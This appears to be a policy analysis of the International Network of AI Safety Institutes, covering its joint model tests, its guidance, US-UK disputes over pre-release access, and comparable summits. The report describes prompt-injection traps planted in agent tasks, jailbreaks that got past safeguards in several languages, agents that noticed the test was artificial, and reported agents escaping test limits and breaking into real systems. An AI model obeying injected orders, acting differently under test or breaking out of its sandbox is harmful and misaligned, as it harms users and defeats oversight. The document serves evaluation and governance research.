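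The launch meeting dealt with AI-generated content, the testing of general-purpose models, and risk assessment. It left most of the rules for later. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* lists governance, structure and the frequency of meetings as matters for the members to discuss. The research money that accompanied the launch stayed under the control of separate funders. The American aid agency pledged $3.8 million, Australia's science agency about $1.4 million a year, and South Korea $1.8 million a year for four years. Foundations and a fund backed by AI developers promised the rest.

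In July 2025 the institutes' directors met in Vancouver, alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The Australian Department of Industry lists every member as present except Kenya. The network met again that December in San Diego, alongside NeurIPS, another leading research conference. At that meeting members confirmed the new name and Britain became coordinator. They planned to meet next at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, and in July they met alongside ICML again, in Seoul. That appears to be their latest meeting as of early December 2026.

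The United States is the only leader before Britain listed in the Network's public documents. They do not give the date its term as chair ended or show whether anyone else led in between. The US centre hosted the San Diego meeting, so the change did not mean that the United States had left the Network. NIST's account of that meeting does not mention Britain's new role.

"Coordinator" sounds like a lesser title than "chair", and the job seems to consist of organising and drafting. The UK government describes it only as helping to shape rigorous approaches to measurement. In February 2026 the British institute, AISI, said it would lead the work of turning members' shared lessons into detailed guidance that year, starting from the eight points of agreement listed in its notice. Neither description gives Britain authority over the other members.

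### The three joint tests

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages), Britain (cybersecurity) | Singapore (fraud and leaks), Britain (cybersecurity) |
| Other participants | Other members gave input, but the report does not name them | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, United States | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea |
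| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Two in each half, names withheld |
| Tasks | School maths, reading, a multilingual test | Harmful requests, hacking tasks | Fraud and leaks of private information, hacking tasks |
| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9 |

In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Llama, a Meta model with open weights, which means that anyone can download and run it. They used three public benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) and met every week to compare results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* acknowledges that at least two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to tell good models apart. That mattered little, because the exercise was a rehearsal to find out how to test together.

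On the maths questions, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet the American team recorded 96.4% and Singapore's team 89.9%. When the teams shared their code and logs, they found that their programs had extracted the model's final answer in different ways and cut off long answers at different points. After they corrected for this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

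The gap on the reading test had another cause. The teams had deliberately written different instructions for the model, and the American team had spent longer on theirs. The model scored 82.7 with the American instructions, 77.5 with Singapore's and 73.3 with Britain's. Two governments testing a new model separately could easily disagree this much about what it can do without either making a mistake.

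In the second exercise, the institutes tested whether a model's safeguards hold in languages other than English. They translated about 700 prompts into nine languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards). Singapore's institute ran the prompts on both models and had a third model grade the answers, and native speakers at the institutes then checked the grades.

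*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Jailbreaks got past the safeguards most often. In Kiswahili, Malay and several other languages, the models sometimes warned that a request was harmful and then gave part of the harmful instructions.

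The automatic grader was a weaker point than the models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists every member's role in all three exercises, along with the grading errors. In six of the ten languages, the grader disagreed with human reviewers more than 5% of the time. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, so the problem was not limited to languages with little online text.

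In the cybersecurity half, Britain ran Mistral Large on a public set of hacking tasks and on a benchmark France had built for its own use. Japan and South Korea translated tasks to see whether language affected the model's hacking ability. This time the teams agreed on the model's instructions before they started, which saved time later, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

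### How the third test worked

The third exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that plan a task and carry it out with software tools instead of only answering questions. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the half on fraud and leaks in enough detail to follow step by step.

1. The institutes collected tasks, mostly from public benchmarks. Some came from tests of chatbots, so the teams changed questions such as "how can I do this" into orders such as "do this for me". Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud.
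2. They wrote imitation tools, such as a mock search of the code-sharing site GitHub, so that an agent could misbehave without harming anyone.
3. They translated the tasks and tools into eight languages, and native speakers checked the translations.
4. Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each language and recorded every step the agents took, including their stated reasoning.
5. Human reviewers and two other models each marked the recordings as a pass or a fail. Singapore kept the models' marks off the reviewers' main sheets, so as not to influence them.

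Some tasks were openly criminal, and the agent passed if it refused. Others were harmless but contained a trap. For example, the agent might have to read a file containing a hidden order to send the user's money to a stranger. To pass, it had to ignore the order without refusing the whole task.

On average, the better model passed 46% of the tasks and the other passed 23%. A fail did not always mean that the agent had done something dangerous. An agent could also fail a harmless task by refusing it or by using a tool wrongly, and in English about 30% of harmless tasks failed for technical reasons.

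The grading models were also less reliable than in the second exercise. One disagreed with the human reviewers on about 23% of tasks and the other on about 28%, usually because they were too lenient. In one case an agent received an order to move money from stolen accounts, and the graders classed the task as harmless.

Seah and colleagues say they were studying methods more than models because the testing of agents was so new. The limitations they list explain that focus. With 156 tasks per language, a difference of two percentage points is only about three tasks. They ran each combination of model and language only once. If a translator changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail and the agent would seem to have failed. Reviewers disagreed about whether some tasks were harmful, such as sending a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. A few agents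 noticed that the setting was artificial, and one carried out a harmful task while advising the user to run such simulations responsibly.

A ranking of models would have meant little under these conditions. Withholding the models' names also let the institutes avoid an argument with the developers, although Seah and colleagues do not give that as a reason.

For the cybersecurity half of the joint exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office each ran the same two sets of hacking tasks, then changed one setting at a time. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that doubling the amount of text an agent could produce, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (word fragments), led to almost no extra successes. More random output made one model less accurate and hardly affected the other. The agents also ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed, so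 the scores may understate what they could do. An institute testing alone with one group of settings would have had trouble telling which results depended on those settings.

### The American absence and the missing fourth test

Seah and colleagues list nine participants in the third exercise, not including the United States. Neither they nor the British, European and Australian accounts explain its absence, so the reason remains unknown. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* mentions ten participating countries, but it covers two exercises and may be counting the American contribution to the earlier one. The US centre's role had already shrunk from helping to lead the first exercise to contributing only comments and analysis on cybersecurity in the second. It had not left the Network, since it was represented in Vancouver when members published the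 results of the third.

Adan and colleagues found no fourth exercise published by October 2026, and the Network's plans after the Seoul meeting mention further guidance but no test. Members may have run one without publishing it. The first three came out within eight months of one another, and nearly seventeen months have passed since the last. By the one-year rule in the first section, the joint tests would count as dormant while the Network itself is active.

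### What smaller members gain

A small institute gets methods from the Network that it would struggle to develop alone. Singapore supplied the other members with guides for marking answers and a tool that calculated the results. Singapore's testing platform, Moonshot, and Britain's, Inspect, are both free to use.

It also gets tests in languages that AI developers tend to neglect. In the second exercise, results in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points between the two models. Kenyan reviewers marked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis. For the third exercise, Kenya added tasks on phishing and impersonation, which brought risks it cared about into a test that other governments used. Canada did similar work for Farsi in both exercises and for Cantonese in the second.

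Institutes also gain standing from taking part, though this is harder to measure. Both full reports, for example, credit four Kenyan authors. Contributing papers is another way to gain standing, as Singapore, Canada and France did in July 2026. AISI summarises the French paper as advice for evaluators with little money to ask first what decision a test will inform, then start with something quick. Such a paper takes few resources to write, and it lets a middle-sized institute advise larger ones.

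Adan and colleagues doubt that this amounts to independence. They distinguish between helping to design a test and controlling the computers and model access needed to run it. Singapore and Britain led and ran tests in all three exercises. Australia ran tests in two, and France, South Korea and the AI Office in one each. Kenya and Canada have no recorded runs. Singapore ran Kenya's fraud tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. The grading models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best placed to spot errors in those languages had the least control over the grading.

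Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence has limits. They worked from published reports, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's. Canada is rich and has the same record as Kenya, so poverty cannot be the whole explanation. Either country may have chosen to specialise in languages. A member could also repeat much of the second exercise alone, because both models have open weights and Singapore put the data online. It would mainly need computing power and staff time.

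Under the proposed remedy, every participant would lead at least one part of a test, including the scoring, with direct access to the models and a written right to publish and reuse the results. This would probably make the smaller members more committed, but it would also slow the work and require more from the institutes with the fewest staff.

### What larger members might lose by sharing

Britain and the United States have the opposite concern, since they know more than the other members and could lose something by sharing it. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) describes three risks. If a trade secret leaked through a partner abroad, companies might stop showing the two institutes their models. Leaked test results could show a rival state which lines of research are promising. Criminals could use the same techniques that safety testers use to draw out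 a model's most harmful abilities.

Thurnherr's proposal has two main questions. Does the information include company secrets, and would a leak help someone build more capable AI or misuse it? The answers sort information into three groups:

| Recommendation | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Testing standards, software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons on how to run an institute |
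| Decide case by case | Early research, detailed test methods, forecasts, test results once a model is on the market |
| Withhold from the Network by default | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights, reports of cyberattacks on AI companies |

Information in the last group might still go to one trusted ally at a time. Thurnherr also sees reasons to share generously. With common standards, companies wouldn't have to satisfy ten different institutes and would have less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. Other institutes could also take on part of the work. But if they all copied the same methods, they might all miss the same flaw.

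The Network has so far behaved much as Thurnherr recommends. The models that its reports identify all have open weights, most of the benchmarks were public, and the later documents are about standards. France's internal hacking benchmark is the clearest exception, since it belongs in the middle group. In February 2026, however, the members listed what to share as an open question. Canada's answer in July, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, favours openness about a test's aims and methods, but AISI notes that it would withhold material such as data on chemical and biological weapons and details of successful jailbreaks.

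This caution makes it easy for members to stay in the Network, because none has to give the others anything it would regret sharing. It also means that most members learn little about the newest models through the Network, although governments set up the institutes mainly to examine such models.

### Do low costs explain why it has lasted?

If the Network survives because it takes little work, its less demanding activities should continue while its more demanding ones decline, and that is roughly what has happened. Meetings and short documents have continued, but the joint tests, which took far more work, have stopped appearing. Vij and colleagues' report on the second exercise lists 46 contributors, and the report on the third lists 70. In the fraud half alone, testing two models in nine languages produced about 2,800 recordings of agents for people to read and mark. The Australian Department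 of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists five outside research groups that Australia drew on for its share of the work.

Members may have stopped the tests for other reasons, such as thinking they had learned enough. Low costs also explain only why nobody needed to close the Network, not why it would stay active. The American AI consortium in the previous section was cheap too, and it apparently went quiet for over a year.

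### Meetings beside conferences

As members planned, every meeting since the launch has been held alongside another event. ICML and NeurIPS take place every year whether or not a government offers to host, and many of the institutes' researchers would probably attend anyway. The summit series has no fixed calendar, and each summit depends on a government volunteering to host.

The events also work as deadlines, which partly makes up for the lack of a secretariat to chase late contributions. Members published the first test at the San Francisco launch, the second on the opening day of the Paris summit, and the third for the Vancouver meeting. They published their points of agreement on 13 February 2026, three days before the New Delhi summit opened, and completed their guidance in time for Seoul.

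Conferences make it easier for institutes to meet but don't give them a reason to. Meeting at a conference is also less convenient for a member that would not otherwise send people there, though it is unclear whether this is why Kenya is missing from the Vancouver list. NeurIPS, usually held in December, will provide a small test in the coming weeks. If the members skip it and still produce new guidance in 2027, the conferences mattered less than they seem to.

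### A technical agenda

The third explanation is that the institutes have avoided subjects on which their governments disagree. The points the institutes agreed on in February 2026 support this, because no government is likely to withdraw over them. They agreed that evaluators should know why they are running a test, describe their methods, check their data and write summaries that a non-specialist can follow.

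The Paris summit in February 2025 also offers some support. The second exercise came out there with an American contribution, even though the United States refused to sign the summit's political statement. But the institutes must have done much of that work before the new administration had settled in, and the Americans were absent from the next exercise, so a technical agenda did not keep every member in every activity.

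The agenda is also partly political. NIST said in February 2026 that the US centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network, and noted that the members' agreement reflected much of the centre's own work. That work included NIST AI 800-2, draft guidance on automated tests that was then open for public comment. The Network's own guidance builds on that draft. The American administration therefore has a reason to stay, because the Network lets it spread American methods at little cost.

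Members also seem to have narrowed the agenda as their governments' priorities changed, and dropping awkward subjects can let them keep meeting for a long time. AI-generated content was one of the three subjects at the launch, and Australia and Canada led a research agenda on it in 2025, but the 2026 announcements leave it out.

The technical agenda is the best of the three explanations for why all ten members have stayed through changes of government and a change of leader. The conferences explain the timing of the work. Low costs made it easier for members to stay but gave them no reason to stay.

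All three leave out how much the Network has relied on Britain and Singapore. The two countries led or helped to lead every joint test, their software ran most of the tests, and Britain now organises the guidance. If a few committed members can do the work of a secretariat, the Network is less secure than its ten members suggest. Records of who attended, who drafted each document and how many staff days each institute gave would show how much of the work the other members do.

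### From joint tests to guidance

The Network published its first guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026), under the name NAAIMES, the initials of its new title. *Best Practice* tells evaluators to define exactly what they want to measure before they choose a benchmark, and to check that the questions are neither too easy nor already in the model's training data. When they compare models, they should always score the answers in the same way, but they may need to word the questions differently to get each model's best performance.

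Much of this advice seems to generalize the lessons of the joint tests. The advice on wording addresses the problem that made the American and British reading scores differ in 2024. The advice to check a sample of automatically graded answers against human judgement reflects a need that the second and third exercises had shown. The case for calling the change progress is that a test of a 2024 model is out of date within months, while a good manual stays useful for longer and can help people who have never heard of the Network.

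The case for decline rests on what the manual leaves out. It covers only automated tests that others have already built. It excludes tests of agents and safeguards, although those were the subjects of the 2025 exercises. For agents, NAAIMES refers readers to guidance from NIST, the research group METR and others. The manual also excludes studies of whether AI helps people do harmful things and of how a model tends to behave when nobody is steering it. Nor does it cover the interpretation of results, even though the founding mission statement made that one of the Network's four areas of work.

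The institutes may have begun with the easiest subject. They say agents come next, and ten governments would have taken much longer to agree on a manual covering every subject. Steady meetings that produce a new kind of output are, by Gray's tests, a sign of change rather than decline.

Still, the institutes have lost something useful by stopping the joint tests. In 2024 the three teams found their errors only because they ran the same test and then read one another's code. Singapore would not have learned from a manual that its score was six points too low. The guidance looks like progress in passing on what the institutes have learned, but it is a poor replacement for testing together. A fourth exercise could check whether the guidance works by having several institutes follow it separately on the same model. If their first scores were closer together than the three teams' were in 2024,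 the members would have good evidence that switching to written guidance was worthwhile.

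## What happens when the United States withholds support or access to models?

Other governments went ahead without the United States when it refused to sign the Paris summit's statement and when it missed the third joint test. The models that the Network has named in its joint tests all have open weights, so the institutes could run them without any company's permission. But an institute can test a new commercial model before its release only if the developer grants access, and most of the leading developers are American. In September 2026 it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute.

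### Why access depends on Washington

British law does not require developers to submit models for testing. When an MP asked in October 2025 about making tests before release compulsory, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, replied that the institute worked with developers voluntarily and had tested more than 30 models since 2023, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

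The American government can make a developer hold a model back in several ways, and did so in the summer of 2026. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after researchers found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls (news.at, *Anthropic gibt Claude Fable 5.2 für alle frei*). A member of the House of Lords complained that Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes' notice (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

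Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In an order in early June, Trump had promised a voluntary process, in which developers would share models with the government 30 days before a wider release, and had ruled out a licensing regime. But OpenAI's executives said this process did not exist yet, according to the University of Georgia's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*.

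In July two unnamed people told CNBC that the companies now needed government approval for the lists of partners who could use their most powerful models. A White House official denied that the government approved releases and called participation voluntary. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* gives both accounts. By August the White House had drawn up a classified cybersecurity review for new models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented jointly on a draft, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* notes that the government showed the final framework only to participating companies. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether it covers sharing with foreign testers.

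A company that received a White House request in September therefore knew that an order could follow.

### September and October, day by day

- 1 September: Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which has relaxed safeguards, to approved partners only. Its announcement limited the model to "a set of U.S. organizations" and said the company was working with the US government to widen access, as Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports. The UK institute had not tested it.
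- First week of September: the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. A Cabinet Office spokesperson confirmed this to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.
- 9 September: the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to the institute. An unnamed British source told the paper that security officials feared the start of a trend. Some officials suspected an American request, but the paper had no confirmation, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.
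- 10 September: the European Commission confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to the older Mythos 5 (The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026)).
- 22 September: Burnham met Trump in New York, on a trip he used to promote a leading role for the institute in AI safety. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", Business Standard reports.
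- 23 September: Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June.
- 24 September: Politico reported the White House request. Its sources were a senior American official and a person familiar with the matter, neither of them named, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*.
- 25 September: a British official, also unnamed, confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg.
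- 11 October: the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn the request. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* adds that this followed lobbying by Narayan, by then the minister for AI.
- 12 October: Narayan announced in a speech that Britain had worked with the US government to keep the institute's early access.

### What officials confirmed

Named officials confirmed the effects of the dispute but not its cause. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged in a September letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's latest model, and said it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. Narayan confirmed in October that access would continue. Accounts of the request, its origin in the Office of the National Cyber Director and the reasons for it all come from unnamed people. The White House, OpenAI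 and Anthropic did not comment when reporters asked about the request, and The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* says none of them immediately responded about its withdrawal.

Nobody has published the text or date of the request, so its link to Mythos 5.1 remains an inference. LBC treats the request as the reason Anthropic withheld the model. Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request. Anthropic's remark about working with the US government also suggests a link, but Bloomberg reported, in a story carried by NDTV Profit, that the company gave the institute no explanation.

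The American official told Politico that reviewing models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model", according to Mint, yet the UK institute had tested GPT-6 Astra earlier that month. OpenAI may have ignored the policy, or the request may have come after those tests. Another possibility is that American testers finished with GPT-6 Astra before the British began. If so, the policy only delayed British testing, and the Mythos 5.1 case was unusual because the delay lasted past the release.

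### What each side wanted

The American case for going first is that the government needs time to protect its own systems before a new model spreads. A model that can find unknown flaws in software is dangerous until somebody repairs them, and government testers often receive a more dangerous version than the public does. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. The target was Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute and a security firm built without deliberately leaving a way in. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of about $168. The institute published these results two months after the dispute, so they did not prompt the request, but they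 make the concern behind it reasonable.

The case for a long delay is weaker. The US centre would be a natural reviewer, but it has far less money than the UK institute and no permanent director. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that the UK institute had more overall capacity and called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent". A slow US review could leave an ally's networks exposed to a model that the ally's own testers had never seen.

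Withholding models from allies also does little to prevent theft from the developers themselves. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports, citing the Financial Times, that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3 on the research organisation RAND's five-level security scale.

Some observers saw a broader political motive. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy institute, argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On that view, a British-led network of institutes that relies on early access could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad (The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* collects this and other reactions, including Brundage's). Trump's "globalist scheme" remark fits that view, though he was talking about worldwide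 rules. The official who spoke to Politico gave security as the aim, but also said that the United States went first "because they're American companies", which suggests that the government also thinks it has a claim to the technology.

According to Enikos's account of Politico's story, the companies had to choose between refusing one of the world's best-resourced government testers and angering the White House. Anthropic had more reason than most to be cautious, because the June controls had taken its best models off the market and it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

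But developers also gain from outside testers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that deeper access, including to prototypes of the company's safeguards, helped government teams find more sophisticated weaknesses. Otherwise, the company's staff or paid contractors would have to do that work, and customers probably give more weight to a government's findings.

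The British government had the most to lose. Early access lets it prepare its defences and gives the country a role in AI policy that its own AI industry would not. Burnham wanted Britain to act as an "honest broker" on global standards, which would be difficult if its testers saw new models only after everyone else. The government never publicly criticised Anthropic or the White House, which makes sense because it has no right to the access it wants back. Officials said the two countries were working closely together and pointed to the GPT-6 Astra tests.

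### Does testing abroad last only while Washington permits it?

McBride thinks the institute's access will not last. He called any British AI strategy that relies on it beyond the next two years "unserious". The events of the autumn give his view some support, since the institute went without a major new model and the reports of restored access followed a change of position in the White House. Even Narayan, who had just won the access back, told Bloomberg that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

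His argument is hard to test because almost any outcome fits it. He could explain continued British testing by saying that Washington permits it, and an end to testing by saying that Washington changed its mind. A developer sharing a model despite an American objection would be stronger evidence. GPT-6 Astra could be such a case, but only if the request already covered it and American testers had not yet finished.

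The quick reversal supports a more hopeful view that allies and companies value the tests enough to restore them. The Telegraph reported the withdrawal 17 days after Politico revealed the request, and 40 days after the release of Mythos 5.1. In September, The Next Web had proposed judging whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception by whether Anthropic's next frontier model reached the UK institute before release. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the institute tested that model, which is behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, before they came out on 9 November. Diario TI reports that the institute also tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November.

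A minister lobbied for the tests, which is good evidence that an ally valued them. The evidence about the companies is thin. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers and technology executives talked, but no report describes OpenAI or Anthropic pressing the White House to give way. The administration's position may also have been changing. Two days before the Telegraph's story, Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, and Reuters saw a softer American stance on international safety work.

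The two views are compatible, because Britain needed Washington's permission and could, for now, persuade Washington to give it. The November tests do not show whether the White House still insists that American testers go first. If American testers now finish with each model before the British start, and both finish before release, the public record would look the same as if the policy had ended. The dates when each government received GPT-6.2 Astra would settle the question.

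A single episode of about six weeks cannot show how often such interruptions happen. IT Pro calls Mythos 5.1 the first Anthropic model to miss the institute's pre-release tests, and The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, calls it the first major model from any company to do so. The second claim is difficult to check because the government does not give a "running commentary" on testing, as Narayan told an MP who asked in January 2026 which companies had given early access to their latest models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Other developers could have refused access without the public knowing.

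The interruption was also too short to show what a lasting one would do. Specialists don't usually resign, and ministers don't usually cut budgets, because an institute went without access to one model. Research on states that leave international organisations is of little help either, because the United States stayed in the Network throughout. The institute it had cut off was the Network's coordinator.

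### Would open models, new laws or British computers help?

The UK's AI Security Institute can test open-weight models whenever it likes, including the strong Chinese ones. In July 2026 it reported that two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. The planned American review does not cover open models, according to GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*.

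An institute can keep its staff skilled and its methods current by testing open models, and these tests show which abilities will soon be available to anyone with enough computing power. But a government cannot use them to get warning about a closed model before its release. Testers also need access to a closed model to measure faults peculiar to it, such as how often its agents break out of a test environment, because an open model that lags by 4 months reveals little about them.

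Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said in September that an institute reliant on volunteers "has no teeth". Legal powers would address that weakness, and British ministers have considered them before. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he intended to make the voluntary agreements compulsory and was confident that Trump would not object, according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. But that July another minister, asked about statutory powers for the institute, answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)).

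In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

A compulsory test under British law would help most when a company is reluctant to give access. It might also help against an informal White House request, because the developer could reply that the law left it no choice. It would help much less against an American export order, since a company facing conflicting orders would probably obey its own government. A law that applied only to products on sale in Britain would also not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic at first offered only to American organisations.

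The EU already had its AI Act, yet ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, needed months of talks to get access to Mythos 5 and still had no access to Mythos 5.1 when it began testing. This is not encouraging, but it is a weak test of the EU's legal powers because the AI Office, not ENISA, enforces the act. A formal demand from the AI Office for a model that Washington wanted to hold back would be a better test.

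At a briefing in July, two months before the dispute, researchers had warned British MPs about this dependence. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) describes how they told the MPs that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. Foreign cloud companies run most of the rest remotely, so they or their governments could make servers in Britain unusable. The day after the briefing, Onwurah's committee published a report warning that the country "may not be able to count even on its allies" for technology.

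The researchers proposed that Britain take control of the computers it needs for critical national functions. This would protect the institute's ability to run open models, and the government has money to start. In June a minister told the Lords that the government was investing £1.6 billion in sovereign AI, including £1.1 billion for a hardware plan. But British computers would not have made access to Mythos 5.1 any more likely, because the developer of a closed model decides whether to share it.

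Their second, more ambitious proposal is for Britain to join Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and perhaps others in building advanced models through a consortium like CERN or the aircraft maker Airbus. The researchers think no middle power is likely to reach the frontier alone. If the consortium succeeded, its members could test at least one leading model without asking Washington. All five countries belong to the Network, so their institutes would then have to judge a model their own governments had paid for.

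## Why did comparable summits and partnerships stop or get absorbed?

The institutes, the summits and the Network are all still active, so studying them alone cannot show what survival requires. Suppose that ten of twenty international bodies survive, and that two of the survivors and none of the bodies that ended had a secretariat. Bodies with a secretariat did better, since both survived while ten of the eighteen without one ended. But an observer who looked only at the survivors would see that eight of the ten had no secretariat, and might conclude that bodies do better without one.

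Four arrangements that stopped, lapsed or merged provide some of the missing comparison. They are not a random sample, and one has since come back.

| Case | Founding sponsor | Staff and cost | Ending | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Security Summits, 2010–2016 | US President Barack Obama | No secretariat; each host paid for its own summit | Leaders closed the series | Five action plans, a contact group, national pledges |
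| Global Partnership on AI, 2020–2024 | Canada and France | Secretariat at the OECD, national expert centres; €54,000 per member | Merged into the OECD's AI work | Name, ministerial council, experts, centres |
| US–China talks on AI, 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | No staff or budget of their own | No second round for 28 months | New talks since September 2026; an agreed channel for reporting incidents |
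| US–EU Trade and Technology Council, 2021–2024 | Biden's administration and the European Commission | Officials from both sides; no joint secretariat | Meetings stopped without an announced decision | Shared AI definitions; contact through the Network |

### A summit series that closed itself

Obama started the Nuclear Security Summits to stop terrorists from getting material for a nuclear bomb. In Prague in April 2009, he set a goal of securing all the world's vulnerable nuclear material within four years. He hosted the first summit in Washington in 2010. Leaders met again in Seoul in 2012, in The Hague in 2014 and in Washington in 2016. Brookings' *Takeaways from Obama's last Nuclear Security Summit* counts 52 countries and four international organisations at the 2016 summit, which was the last.

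The Nuclear Security Summits are the closest match to the AI summits. Leaders attended in person, the host country changed, and there was no treaty or permanent staff. Groups of countries that wanted to go further than the rest signed separate pledges, which diplomats called "gift baskets."

The leaders chose to end the series, announcing in the White House's *Nuclear Security Summit 2016 Communiqué* (2016) that the meeting "marks the end of the Nuclear Security Summit process in this format". Obama's term in office probably set the date. Leaders had kept meeting after his four-year goal expired in 2013, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report* still found gaps in the global system, so neither that deadline nor completing the work explains the timing. Obama had less than ten months left as president. By closing the series then, he could arrange the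 handover himself rather than leave it to a successor who might have no interest in it. Records of the preparatory talks would show whether governments reasoned this way.

Russia attended the first three nuclear security summits and boycotted the fourth. It announced the boycott in late 2014, after its annexation of Crimea had badly damaged its relations with the West, and said it preferred to work through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The boycott did not stop the series, since the other countries met without Russia, but it made another summit less useful because Russia holds the world's largest stock of material usable in nuclear weapons.

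The boycott also weakened the handover. At the last summit, the participants adopted action plans for five existing bodies: the United Nations, the IAEA, Interpol, the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, and a partnership against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The plans are voluntary and commit only the countries that adopted them. Russia, which was absent, belongs to the UN, the IAEA and Interpol and had a strong voice in all three. However, the handover also moved the work to the IAEA, where Russia had said it was willing to discuss it.

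To track the commitments, 29 countries created a Nuclear Security Contact Group, according to the Arms Control Association's *Summit Looks Ahead Amid Concerns*. Under its founding statement, in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents (2016), senior officials are meant to meet every year alongside the IAEA's General Conference, promote and assess the commitments, and look for new problems. This is inexpensive, like the Network's practice of meeting beside research conferences. The group can also recommend further summits, as World Nuclear News' *Leaders pledge to build on security summit series* notes, but governments have not used this option to restart the series.

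The AI summits differ from the nuclear summits in three ways. Their founder, Rishi Sunak, lost office eight months after the first one, and other governments carried on. Obama was president for all four nuclear summits, so that series never had to continue without its founder in office. The nuclear summits could also hand their work to an agency with inspectors, a budget and decades of experience, while no international body of that kind exists for advanced AI. Finally, governments own or license most nuclear material, so a leader can promise to remove it from a site and then do so. Most leaders at an AI summit have no comparable control over advanced models.

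### A partnership with staff that merged into the OECD

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) lasted only four years as a separate body, although it had much of what the summits and the Network lack, including formal members, ministerial meetings, a secretariat and research centres.

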